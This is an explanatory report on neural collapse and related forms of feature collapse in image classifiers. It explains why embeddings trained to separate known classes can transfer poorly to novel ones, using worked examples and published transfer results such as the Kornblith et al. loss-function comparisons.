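# How training embeddings to separate known classes loses information about new ones

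## What are learned embeddings, and what does "more discriminative" mean?

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained neural network assigns to an input such as a photograph. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes the usual design of an image classification network, in which many layers turn an image x into a vector h(x) and a last linear layer turns h(x) into a label. The vector h(x) is the embedding, the layers that compute it are the encoder, and the last layer is the classifier. The classifier has one weight vector w and one offset b for each class, computes each class's score as w·h(x) + b, and outputs the class with the highest score. Its only input is the embedding, so two photographs with the same embedding get the same label, however different they look.

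Suppose an encoder is trained on labelled photographs of a hundred dog breeds, and an ornithologist later wants to use it to sort pictures of birds. The breeds are the known classes, because the encoder was trained on labelled examples of them. Any class without labelled examples in that training is novel, including the bird species and a hundred-and-first dog breed. Sparrows are a novel class even if the ornithologist has thousands of labelled pictures of them, or if an unlabelled sparrow appeared in the background of a beagle photograph used in training.

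The dog classifier can't do this job because its hundred outputs are all breeds, so it would label every sparrow as a breed of dog. The encoder may still be useful. *Hyperspherical embedding for novel class classification* (2021) gives the usual reasons for reusing one: there are few labelled examples of the new classes, or training another model takes too many resources.

### Distances and prototypes

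Sorting birds by their embeddings requires a measure of distance. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The choice can change which neighbour is nearer. From (1, 0), the point (1, 1) is nearer than (10, 0) by Euclidean distance (1 against 9) but farther by cosine distance (about 0.29 against 0). Many methods first scale every embedding to length one, which makes the order of neighbours the same under both distances, because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b). Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024) rely on this equivalence throughout their analysis in *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*.

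A prototype is a single vector that represents a class. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell et al., 2017) computes it as the mean of the embeddings of the class's labelled examples. The ornithologist would embed five labelled wren photographs and average the five vectors, do the same for sparrows, and give each new photograph the label of the nearer average. *IPEC* (2026) still starts from this rule.

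Some authors also use a class's weight vector in the classifier as that class's prototype. The two are closely related. For an embedding z and a prototype c, ‖z − c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2c·z + ‖c‖². The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest c·z − ‖c‖²/2, which is the score from a linear classifier with weights c and bias −‖c‖²/2.

An average represents a class well if the class forms one cluster. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) points out that a single mean under-represents a class whose images fall into several visual sub-groups, and suggests using several prototypes per class instead. Mallards could be such a class, because males and females look so different that the mean of their embeddings may lie where there are no mallard embeddings.

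### Three ways to use an encoder on novel classes

The option that takes the least computation is to leave the encoder unchanged. Its outputs are then called frozen features, and a new photograph gets the label of the nearest labelled embedding, the majority label among the k nearest, or the label of the nearest prototype. *Few-Shot Classification of Skin Lesions from Dermoscopic Images by Meta-Learning Representative Embeddings* (2022) keeps the encoder fixed at test time and assigns each image to the lesion class whose prototype is closest in Euclidean distance.

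A linear probe also keeps the encoder frozen, but trains a new linear classifier on top of it. Unlike plain distances, a probe can weight some directions of the embedding and ignore others. Suppose one coordinate reflects the bird's pose and varies with a standard deviation of ten units in both species, while another is 0 for every wren and 1 for every sparrow. The averages of five wrens and five sparrows will typically differ by about six units along the pose coordinate by chance, so the nearest prototype depends mostly on pose. A probe with enough labelled examples can rely on the other coordinate and make no errors. If that coordinate were 0 for both species, no classifier on these features could do better than guessing. A probe therefore helps to tell whether prototypes did badly because the information is missing from the embedding or because it is small compared with other variation.

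Full fine-tuning continues training the whole network on the bird labels, starting from the weights learned from the dogs. The embedding itself changes, and it may recover details that the dog training discarded, since the photographs still contain them. This takes more computation and usually more labels. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes as training on new tasks overwriting what the network had learned for earlier ones. Strictly, the birds are no longer novel classes once the encoder has been trained on their labels, so the question of what an embedding has lost is primarily about frozen features. A poor result with frozen features does not show how well fine-tuning would work.

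Even with the encoder frozen, the choice of test can change which encoder comes out ahead, so a claim that one embedding transfers better is incomplete without the test used. Turgut and Rueckert (2026), in *Breaking Feature Collapse in Self-Supervised Time Series Encoders*, tested encoders for time series, such as heart traces and weather records, with nearest neighbours, with a linear classifier, and with only five labelled examples per class. On an archive of 120 datasets, their encoder of 7.1 million parameters scored higher than an older one of 128 million in the five-example test (63.2 against 62.4 per cent balanced accuracy) but lower with a linear classifier (77.2 against 78.2). The gaps are small, and these encoders were trained without class labels.

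### "More discriminative"

An embedding is discriminative for a given set of classes when distances within each class are small and distances between classes are large. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) describes the goal of prototypical networks in these terms. The word has a different meaning in statistics, where a discriminative model estimates the label from the input, as opposed to a generative model, which describes how the inputs are distributed. This report uses the first meaning, which is a matter of degree, so one embedding can be more discriminative than another.

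Only the ratio of the distances counts. Doubling every embedding doubles every Euclidean distance and changes no nearest neighbour. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, accordingly divide the variance of the embeddings around their own class means by their total variance around the overall mean:

Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T)

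Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, Σ_T is the total covariance matrix, and the trace Tr adds up the variances over all coordinates. Total variance is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between class means, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when all beagles share one embedding, all poodles share another, and so on, and 1 when every breed has the same mean embedding. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) includes related measures such as class separation, which uses cosine distances.

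One embedding can be more discriminative than another without being more accurate. Two dog-breed encoders may both classify every test photograph correctly, even if one forms loose clusters and the other, more discriminative one shrinks each breed almost to a point. Two beagles can still differ by coat, pose, or background in the loose embedding, but little of that variation remains in the tight one.

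An embedding is also more discriminative only with respect to particular classes. It can separate dog breeds well and bird species poorly. The ornithologist needs each species to form a compact cluster, well separated from the others. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that earlier analyses of classification from a few examples emphasize compactness relative to separation for rules based on class averages. But training on dog labels rewards these properties only for breeds. Whether bird species become easier or harder to tell apart as the breed clusters tighten is an empirical question.

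Training can harm the embeddings of new classes, such as the birds, in several ways. Feature collapse occurs when different inputs, such as a wren and a sparrow, get nearly the same embedding. Lost dimensions are directions in the embedding space along which the embeddings hardly vary, so a vector of several hundred numbers may carry only a few dozen numbers' worth of differences. Prototype fragmentation, which is a descriptive label rather than a standard term, occurs when one new class is scattered over the regions of several known classes, such as when some robins land among the terriers and others among the spaniels.

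### What researchers mean by "feature collapse"

"Feature collapse", by contrast, is an established term, and the trouble is that researchers attach it to different things.

In research on uncertainty, where the aim is a network that flags inputs unlike its training data, "feature collapse" means that the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the embeddings of familiar ones. Postels and colleagues (2021) trace the term to a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. A follow-up by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrates the problem on a toy dataset of two classes, each a cluster of points in the plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. A network without special constraints mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and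 a marked point from an unrelated region landed on top of one of the classes.

In their image experiments, accuracy on the known classes was a poor indicator of this. One model, with 93.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), distinguished those photographs from pictures of house numbers no better than chance. A version whose encoder had to approximately preserve distances was 95.7 per cent accurate and scored 0.96 at distinguishing the two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

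Jimenez and Katzfuss illustrate the same failure with a mouse and a network trained only on cats and dogs. In the middle layers, the mouse and the cat are still far apart. By the last layer before the classifier, the difference has vanished, and the network classifies the mouse as a cat. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) uses "feature collapse" more loosely, for any case in which a model discards important parts of the input during training.

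Feature collapse is easy to confuse with shrinkage within a known class, where all beagles sit at nearly one point. Papyan and colleagues call this shrinkage variability collapse and treat it as one part of neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach late in training. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses "class collapse" for the extreme case of zero variance within classes. Jimenez and Katzfuss describe neural collapse as "closely related to but distinct from" feature collapse, but still use the variance ratio above as a stand-in for feature collapse, with a cutoff of 0.2. This shortcut is sensible when only the training classes are available, but it is imperfect because the beagles could in principle shrink to a point while the birds stay well spread out somewhere else.

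Self-supervised encoders, which train without labels, can fail more drastically. A common recipe takes two altered copies of a photograph, such as two different crops, and penalises the distance between their embeddings. An encoder that outputs the same vector c for every photograph has a penalty of ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that the constant encoder is a global minimiser of one such training objective. Jha and colleagues call this outcome embedding collapse, and working methods all include some way to prevent it. A dog-breed encoder that collapsed would fail at its own task, since a constant vector does not separate a beagle from a poodle.

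Collapse can also be partial. In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish complete collapse, where the output is constant, from dimensional collapse, which they connect with strong correlations between the axes of the embedding. Dimensional collapse is the usual name for "lost dimensions". Turgut and Rueckert use "feature collapse" in roughly this sense, for output vectors that resemble one another and span only a fraction of the available dimensions.

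In *Feature Collapse*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2024) use the term for a desirable outcome, in which inputs that play the same role in a task receive the same feature. For example, two patches of grass may differ in their pixels but both count as grass. For their mathematical analysis, they built artificial sentences from twelve words that belong to three concepts (vegetable, dairy and meat). Swapping words within a concept, such as butter for cheese, never changes the class of the sentence. They proved that, with very large samples and some symmetry assumptions, a small network with a normalisation step gives words of the same concept the same embedding in its first layer. Without that step, common words get large embeddings and rare words small ones, so words of the same concept don't all share an embedding. In their experiments,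 shared embeddings coincided with good performance on new sentences.

This definition depends on the task. A wren and a sparrow on the lawn behind a dog are equally irrelevant to naming the dog's breed, so an encoder that represents both birds with the same feature does well by the standard of Laurent and colleagues. But the ornithologist, who needs to sort birds, can't use that feature to tell a wren from a sparrow.

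From here on, "feature collapse" means mapping different inputs to nearly the same embedding, even if this does no harm. Neural collapse does this within each known class, and complete collapse is the extreme in which all inputs share one embedding. "Model collapse", the subject of the review by Xie and Hu, is a separate problem in which generative models get worse when they train on synthetic data.

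## Why does training on class labels discard information?

A dog-breed encoder can lose the difference between a beagle puppy and an adult beagle because its training loss depends only on the classifier's breed scores. Most image classifiers minimise cross-entropy. The network converts the scores s₁, …, s_K for the K known classes to probabilities p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and the loss for one photograph is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. If photographs of a beagle puppy and an adult beagle have the same scores, they have the same loss, however different their embeddings are. No term in the loss preserves the difference between the embeddings, and regularisation and continued training both tend to shrink it.

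### What the loss ignores and what it shrinks

The derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding h shows which directions of the embedding matter:

∂(−log p_y)/∂h = Σ_c p_c (w_c − w_y)

Here w_c is the classifier's weight vector for class c. The right-hand side combines differences between weight vectors, and K weight vectors differ from one another in at most K − 1 independent directions. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has 512-dimensional embeddings, so with a hundred breeds the loss acts directly on at most 99 of those dimensions. Moving an embedding along any of the other 413 changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. If the dog's age varied along one of them, cross-entropy would neither preserve that variation nor remove it.

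Along the directions that do affect the probabilities, cross-entropy favours similar embeddings within a class. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Two beagle photographs with margins of 2 and 8 have an average loss of about 0.064, but if both had a margin of 5, the same average, their average loss would be about 0.007. The loss also never reaches zero at a finite margin, so training keeps changing the embeddings after the network has classified every training photograph correctly.

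Regularisation can shrink variation in all directions. Its usual form, weight decay, penalises the squared size of the network's weights, so a weight that only helps to separate puppies from adults adds to the penalty without lowering the loss. Theorists often study this in the unconstrained features model, a simplified model that treats the embedding h of each training photograph as a free variable. Suppose the penalty falls on the squared length of the embeddings. Within a class, the average squared length equals the squared length of the class mean plus the variance around that mean. Replacing every beagle's embedding with the beagle mean removes the variance term and can't raise the average loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of h. The best solution therefore has no variation within classes.

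A real encoder can't place each photograph independently, since the same weights process all of them. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that within-class variation also collapses in complete networks, provided that the first layer is wide, at least the last two layers are linear, and training uses gradient descent with weight decay. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) builds on this result to show that the collapse can come long after the network has fitted its training data, depending on the strength of the weight decay.

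### Neural collapse and its K − 1 dimensions

Papyan and colleagues observed the end state of this process before anyone had proved much about it. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets, for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training data), and kept going well after the networks had stopped making training errors. The embeddings and the classifier approached four properties together, which define neural collapse:

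- NC1: The variation within each class vanishes, as the embeddings of its training images converge on the class mean.
- NC2: The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The angles are as wide as equal angles can be, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two means.
- NC3: The classifier's weight vectors become proportional to these centred class means.
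- NC4: The classifier comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

The class means in NC2 form a regular simplex. Two means lie opposite each other on a line, three form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and four form a tetrahedron. For any K classes, the simplex has K − 1 dimensions. When the classes are equally frequent, the centred means add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others and together they can't span more than K − 1 dimensions. The simplex uses all K − 1 equally. Once NC1 also holds, there is no other variation, so the training embeddings for a hundred breeds vary in only 99 dimensions, however many numbers each embedding contains.

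Centring the class means can change how many dimensions they span. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analysed the unconstrained features model with a squared-error loss and balanced classes. As the penalty on the classifier's offsets increased, the uncentred class means moved from a simplex to a set of mutually perpendicular vectors. K perpendicular vectors span K dimensions, but subtracting their average leaves K − 1, so the differences between classes still occupy K − 1 dimensions.

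Someone who cares only about the known classes has a reason to let this happen, because training further after training errors reach zero can improve test accuracy. Papyan and colleagues compared test accuracy at the first epoch without training errors with test accuracy at the last epoch. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, although the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. The largest fall, from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent, was on ImageNet, the biggest of the datasets.

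### Sufficient for one set of labels

In information theory, the mutual information I(Z;Y) measures how much knowing an embedding Z reduces uncertainty about a label Y. The embedding is sufficient for the label if it carries as much information about Y as the photograph X does, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

Suppose a dog encoder maps every photograph to the point for its breed. Its embedding is sufficient for breed. Now let V be the dog's age group, with puppies and adults equally common in every breed. The photograph shows the age group clearly, so I(X;V) is close to one bit. The embedding depends only on breed, which is independent of age group, so I(Z;V) = 0.

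No later processing of the embedding can recover the lost information. The data processing inequality states that I(f(Z);V) ≤ I(Z;V) for any function f of the embedding alone. This applies to a larger classifier, a clustering algorithm, or a second network on top of the embedding. Recovering the dog's age requires going back to the photograph, as fine-tuning does, or to an earlier layer that still represents the age.

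Discarding this information can help with the original labels. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (Wang and Palmer, 2023) argues that the collapsed class means approximate a minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps the information about the training labels and as little else as possible. It also argues that collapse improves accuracy on new images of the known classes when it approaches this optimum. The argument concerns only the labels used in training, so it is consistent with losing information about other labels.

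### Ten classes at two points

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses an example to show how much information training on class labels could discard. Ten equally frequent image classes are relabelled as two groups of five, and a network is trained on the group labels alone. If the network then maps every new image to one of two points, a classifier on the embedding can give at most two answers. It can therefore recognise at most two of the ten original classes, and its accuracy can't exceed 20 per cent. By the same reasoning, the ceiling for M equally frequent classes at K points is K/M.

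The example assumes collapse on new images, whereas neural collapse is a finding about training images. Hui and colleagues therefore define collapse separately for each. In train collapse, all training images of a class converge on one point as training continues. In strong test collapse, new images converge on the point of their correct class. Weak test collapse requires only that each new image converges on one of the K points, even if it is the wrong one, which is enough to produce the 20 per cent ceiling.

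They argue that strong test collapse is unrealistic because their definition requires it for training sets of every size. Even a network trained on ten images would have to send every new image to the right point. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but it did not occur in their experiments. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. Variation within classes usually became very small on the training images, with exceptions such as VGG on CIFAR-10, but it never became negligible on the test images.

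When Hui and colleagues increased the training set of a ResNet-18 from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, within-class variation at the end of training fell on test images but rose on training images. They trained for a finite time, so the result does not show what would happen if training continued indefinitely. But it does mean that measuring collapse on training images is a poor substitute for measuring it on new images, let alone on new classes.

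The 20 per cent ceiling is thus a limiting case that real networks approach to varying degrees, and some may not approach it at all. Hui and colleagues note that networks trained on huge datasets often make less than one full pass through the data, so they never fit their training set closely enough for train collapse, yet they can still be accurate.

### What happens to transfer as training continues

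To test whether partial collapse still does harm, Hui and colleagues trained networks on two broad groups, saved copies at different stages, and used each copy as the starting point for learning the finer classes. One network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits using 1,000 images, and then learned all ten digits from 500 others. A ResNet-18 learned to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal using 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, and then learned the eight classes from another 10,000. In both cases, copies with less within-class variation on the original training images tended to be less accurate on the finer task.

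This is weaker evidence of lost information than it may appear. Hui and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, so the encoder could relearn discarded details from the images. The lower accuracy shows that the more collapsed copies were worse starting points, but other changes during long training could also explain this. Hui and colleagues left out linear probes on frozen features, saying only that these performed much worse than fine-tuning. That would be consistent with the embeddings having lost the finer distinctions, but it is hard to judge without figures.

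Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, trained a ResNet-18 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and tested its frozen embeddings after every epoch. On test images from CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour retrieval and clustering kept improving. But new classifiers trained on the embeddings for two other image datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, did best with embeddings from around the middle of the ResNet's training and worse with later ones.

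Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to over-compression. Their theory, the information bottleneck, describes training as a balance between keeping information about the label and compressing the input. They estimated mutual information during training and found that the embeddings' information about the labels of the other two datasets also peaked and then fell.

Researchers have directly observed the decline in accuracy, but the explanation is more contested. Sakamoto and Sato point out that the mutual information between input and embedding can be infinite for a network without randomness and with continuous embeddings. A finite estimate therefore depends on the estimation method. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2021 review by Geiger that considers a general compression phase more likely to be absent than present. A new classifier's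 accuracy could also drop because the information is still in the embedding but has become harder to use.

### Original classes inside collapsed clusters

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found a clear case of information surviving in that way. They paired the ten CIFAR-10 classes without regard to meaning, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and gave each pair a single label. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels for 350 epochs and confirmed that the usual measures of neural collapse fell as expected.

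Another measurement was the average squared distance between the embeddings of images from each pair of original classes. Early in training, the embeddings formed ten clusters, one for each original class, although the network had only five labels to learn. Clusters that shared a label later moved closer together. Even at the end, two dogs were typically closer to each other than a dog was to an aeroplane, although dogs and aeroplanes had the same label. Plots of each merged class still showed two separate groups, and training for 1,000 epochs did not remove them.

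Yang and colleagues tested how much of the original ten-class structure survived by trying to recover it without the original labels. Within each of the five merged classes, they reduced the training embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that preserves which points are neighbours, and divided them into two clusters. They then used the ten cluster labels to train a linear classifier on the full-size embeddings. The classifier was over 93 per cent accurate on the ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten original labels.

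If every image had landed on one of five points, accuracy could not have exceeded the K/M ceiling of 50 per cent. Weaker collapse on test images does not explain the result, because the clusters came from training images, where collapse is strongest. Yang and colleagues supplied the number of clusters. Because clusters have no names, they also tried the possible matches between clusters and classes and reported the best. These choices helped, but neither could have produced 93 per cent accuracy if the embeddings had not kept the classes apart.

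How much information survives depends on how different the merged classes are. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100, using its 20 official groups of five related classes. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from bicycles and motorcycles, but bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other, as did crabs and lobsters. When the researchers merged the hundred classes at random, the original classes were much easier to separate. Fine distinctions, such as wren versus sparrow, are therefore the most likely to be lost.

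The hidden structure also depends on the architecture. It appeared in DenseNet as well as ResNet, but not in VGG, even early in training, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated clusters with two labels, keeps clusters with the same label apart. The proof requires high-dimensional inputs and several other conditions, so it shows that ordinary gradient descent can produce such structure, but not how common it is.

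The unconstrained features model doesn't account for these findings. It treats embeddings as free variables and ignores the content of the images, so it can't predict that dogs and aeroplanes will stay apart under a shared label. In a real network, similar images tend to get similar embeddings because they pass through the same weights.

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) provides more recent evidence from a model trained on many more classes. Its encoder learns to match images of organisms with text embeddings of their taxonomic names. After extensive training, image embeddings still varied within species, in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. As the derivative above shows, a classification loss does not directly move embeddings in directions like these.

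The paper gives two reasons why this encoder did not collapse. Its prototypes come from text, so they need not form a simplex, and the theory of neural collapse usually assumes balanced classes and more embedding dimensions than classes. Because of the second reason, the K − 1 result may not apply to encoders with very large sets of labels. If K − 1 exceeds the number of embedding dimensions, the formula no longer implies that any dimensions are lost.

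### Erased or only made small

Training can erase a distinction or just shrink it. If puppies and adult dogs have exactly the same embedding, no classifier can recover the difference from it. If a small gap remains, a linear probe can amplify it, but the probe also amplifies any other variation in the same direction. The wrens and sparrows, whose pose varied more than their species coordinate, are an example of a small gap that a probe can amplify.

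Suppose puppies and adults are equally common and their mean embeddings are a distance δ apart. Along the line through the two means, each group's embeddings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If δ is ten times σ, the best cut-off misclassifies fewer than one dog in a million. If δ equals σ, it misclassifies about 31 per cent, and if δ is a tenth of σ, about 48 per cent, almost as many as guessing would.

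Training can therefore shrink the whole beagle cluster a thousandfold without making puppies harder to separate from adults, as long as the ratio of δ to σ stays the same. The cluster may then look like a single point compared with the distances between known classes, but a classifier can still tell the puppies from the adults.

A similar ratio appears in a theorem by Sakamoto and Sato about the information that an embedding retains beyond the label. To avoid infinite values, they add a small amount of random noise to the embedding. With the embeddings scaled so that the longest has length one, they prove that

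I(Z;X|Y) ≤ v / (2σ²)

where v is the average variance within classes and σ² is now the variance of the added noise in each coordinate. If v is 0.02 and σ² is 0.01, at most one nat (about 1.4 bits) of information about the image remains beyond its label. If training reduces v to 0.0002, the limit falls to a hundredth of a nat. But if the noise variance is also a hundred times smaller, the limit is one nat again. A collapsing cluster therefore loses information relative to a given level of noise, and v must be exactly zero before the theorem guarantees a complete loss at every level.

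Information erased in the last layer may survive in earlier layers of the encoder. Hui and colleagues measured the three hidden layers of a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. They call this experiment preliminary, but the result fits the earlier example of the mouse and the cat.

A small distinction may be almost as unhelpful to the ornithologist as an erased one. Yang and colleagues used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to find the hidden groups and fit a classifier to them. Five labelled wrens and five labelled sparrows give a classifier far less evidence about which faint direction to amplify. Their encoder had also trained on thousands of images each of dogs and aeroplanes, under a shared label, so its weights had adapted to both, whereas an encoder trained only on dogs has had no exposure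 to birds.

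## Do embeddings that separate known classes better serve new classes worse?

Embeddings that separate known classes better usually serve new classes worse when the encoder stays frozen and the new classes differ from the known ones. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found this across nine ways of training the same image network. Researchers who study learning from a few examples have reported that tighter clusters instead make new classes easier to learn. Both findings can be right because they come from very different tests.

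### Nine objectives, one network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained eight networks for each of nine training objectives, after tuning the settings on about 50,000 held-out images. They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes on eight other datasets, including Birdsnap (500 bird species) and Stanford Cars (196 car classes).

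The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, described in the previous section. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100 per cent and spreads the remainder over all classes. Dropout sets random parts of the embedding to zero during training. Three objectives constrain the last layer, one by adding extra weight decay, one by penalising large scores, and one by rescaling the scores to a fixed length. Cosine softmax computes each score from the angle between the embedding and the class's weight vector. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no decision, and squared error penalises the squared difference between each score and a target value.

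To compare the embeddings, they used a measure of class separation:

R² = 1 − (mean cosine distance within classes) / (mean cosine distance overall)

If two classes are the same size, half of all image pairs come from the same class. If the average distance is 0.2 for those pairs and 1.0 for the rest, the overall average is 0.6, and R² is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 0.67. For equally frequent classes and embeddings of length one, R² is one minus the variance ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T) from the first section, so a higher R² means greater separation. Kornblith and colleagues measured R² on ImageNet's training images, so it describes only the known classes.

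The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the plain average over all eight transfer datasets.

| Objective | ImageNet | R² | Birdsnap | Cars | Pets | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 76.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 74.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 74.6 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 74.2 |
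| Score normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 50.7 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 69.9 |
| Extra weight decay | 77.7 | 0.572 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 72.4 |
| Score penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 70.6 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 65.8 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 48.3 |

All eight alternatives separated the ImageNet classes more than softmax did, and all except squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. On other tasks, none matched softmax on average. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on Cars.

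The rank correlation between separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93, so ranking the objectives by separation almost reverses their ranking by transfer. Score normalisation is the clearest exception, because it separates the known classes less than extra weight decay does but also transfers worse. With only nine objectives, the exact coefficient deserves little weight, but the direction is more certain. In the appendices to *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, the same nine objectives gave a similar pattern with a different network, Inception v3, where cosine softmax scored 38.0 per cent on Cars and softmax scored 64.4 per cent.

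The pattern also held for chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On the larger of two test sets (22,431 images), softmax features were significantly better than all the others at detecting four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

### Changing separation within one loss

The nine objectives differ in many ways besides separation. Varying the temperature τ in cosine softmax gives a cleaner comparison, because it changes separation but not the form of the loss. The score for a class is cos(h, w)/τ + b, where h is the embedding, and w and b are the class's weight vector and offset.

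Suppose a beagle photograph's cosine with the beagle weight vector is 0.1 higher than its cosine with the poodle vector, and the offsets are equal. At τ = 0.01 the scores differ by 10, which means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of beagle, and the loss has almost nothing left to gain. At τ = 0.08 they differ by only 1.25, or odds of 3.5 to 1. The loss then keeps pushing the beagle closer to its own weight vector and away from the poodle's, so a higher temperature should produce tighter classes. The results of Kornblith and colleagues bear this out:

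| τ | ImageNet | R² | Birdsnap | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 57.2 | 62.9 | 91.7 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 92.2 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 50.3 | 45.1 | 91.7 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 35.5 | 25.7 | 89.3 |

The lowest temperature gave the worst ImageNet accuracy and the best transfer on all eight datasets except Pets. From 0.04 upwards, separation kept rising and transfer got worse, with accuracy on Cars falling by almost 20 points, while ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.1 points.

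At τ = 0.02, cosine softmax had nearly the same separation as ordinary softmax and the same ImageNet accuracy. It averaged 74.9 per cent over the eight datasets, compared with 76.0 per cent for ordinary softmax. So most of the large gap in the first table is associated with the level of separation rather than with the cosine formula itself.

The sweep still doesn't prove that separation itself causes the worse performance on new classes. Temperature also changes the size of the gradients, and Kornblith and colleagues had to rescale the loss because training was unstable below τ = 0.05. R² may track some other change, since a tight cluster can keep its internal structure. But the probes in this experiment had tuned regularisation and plenty of labelled images, so they could have amplified faint differences. Their very poor results on cars suggest that the distinctions between cars had either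 vanished or become hard to find among other variation.

### Where the penalty disappears

Full fine-tuning removes nearly all of the gap between objectives. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on each new dataset, softmax and cosine softmax both reached 91.3 per cent accuracy on Cars. Average accuracy over eight datasets ranged only from 85.1 to 86.4 per cent across the nine objectives. Some larger differences remained, such as 63.4 versus 56.9 per cent on SUN397, a dataset of scenes.

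The reason is probably that the choice of objective mainly affects the network's late layers, which are also the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer, measuring how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The early and middle layers were much alike under every objective, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network. In the final embedding, 92.8 per cent of values were non-zero with softmax, but fewer than 25 per cent were with cosine softmax, score normalisation or squared error.

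Some ways of raising accuracy on the known classes make an embedding worse for new ones, but higher accuracy is not itself the cause. A stronger form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) raised softmax's ImageNet accuracy from 77.0 to 77.7 per cent and left R² almost unchanged, at 0.353. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, a 2025 paper on reusing trained networks, also cites a 2019 finding that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better after fine-tuning on other image tasks.

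The answer also depends on whether the "new" classes were really absent from training. Of the 37 breeds in Pets, 25 correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues classified Pets with 71.2 per cent accuracy without any further training, by matching each ImageNet class to a breed. On Cars, which shares no classes with ImageNet, the same method gave 4.0 per cent. Pets is the only dataset where several objectives that separate classes more than softmax does also beat it.

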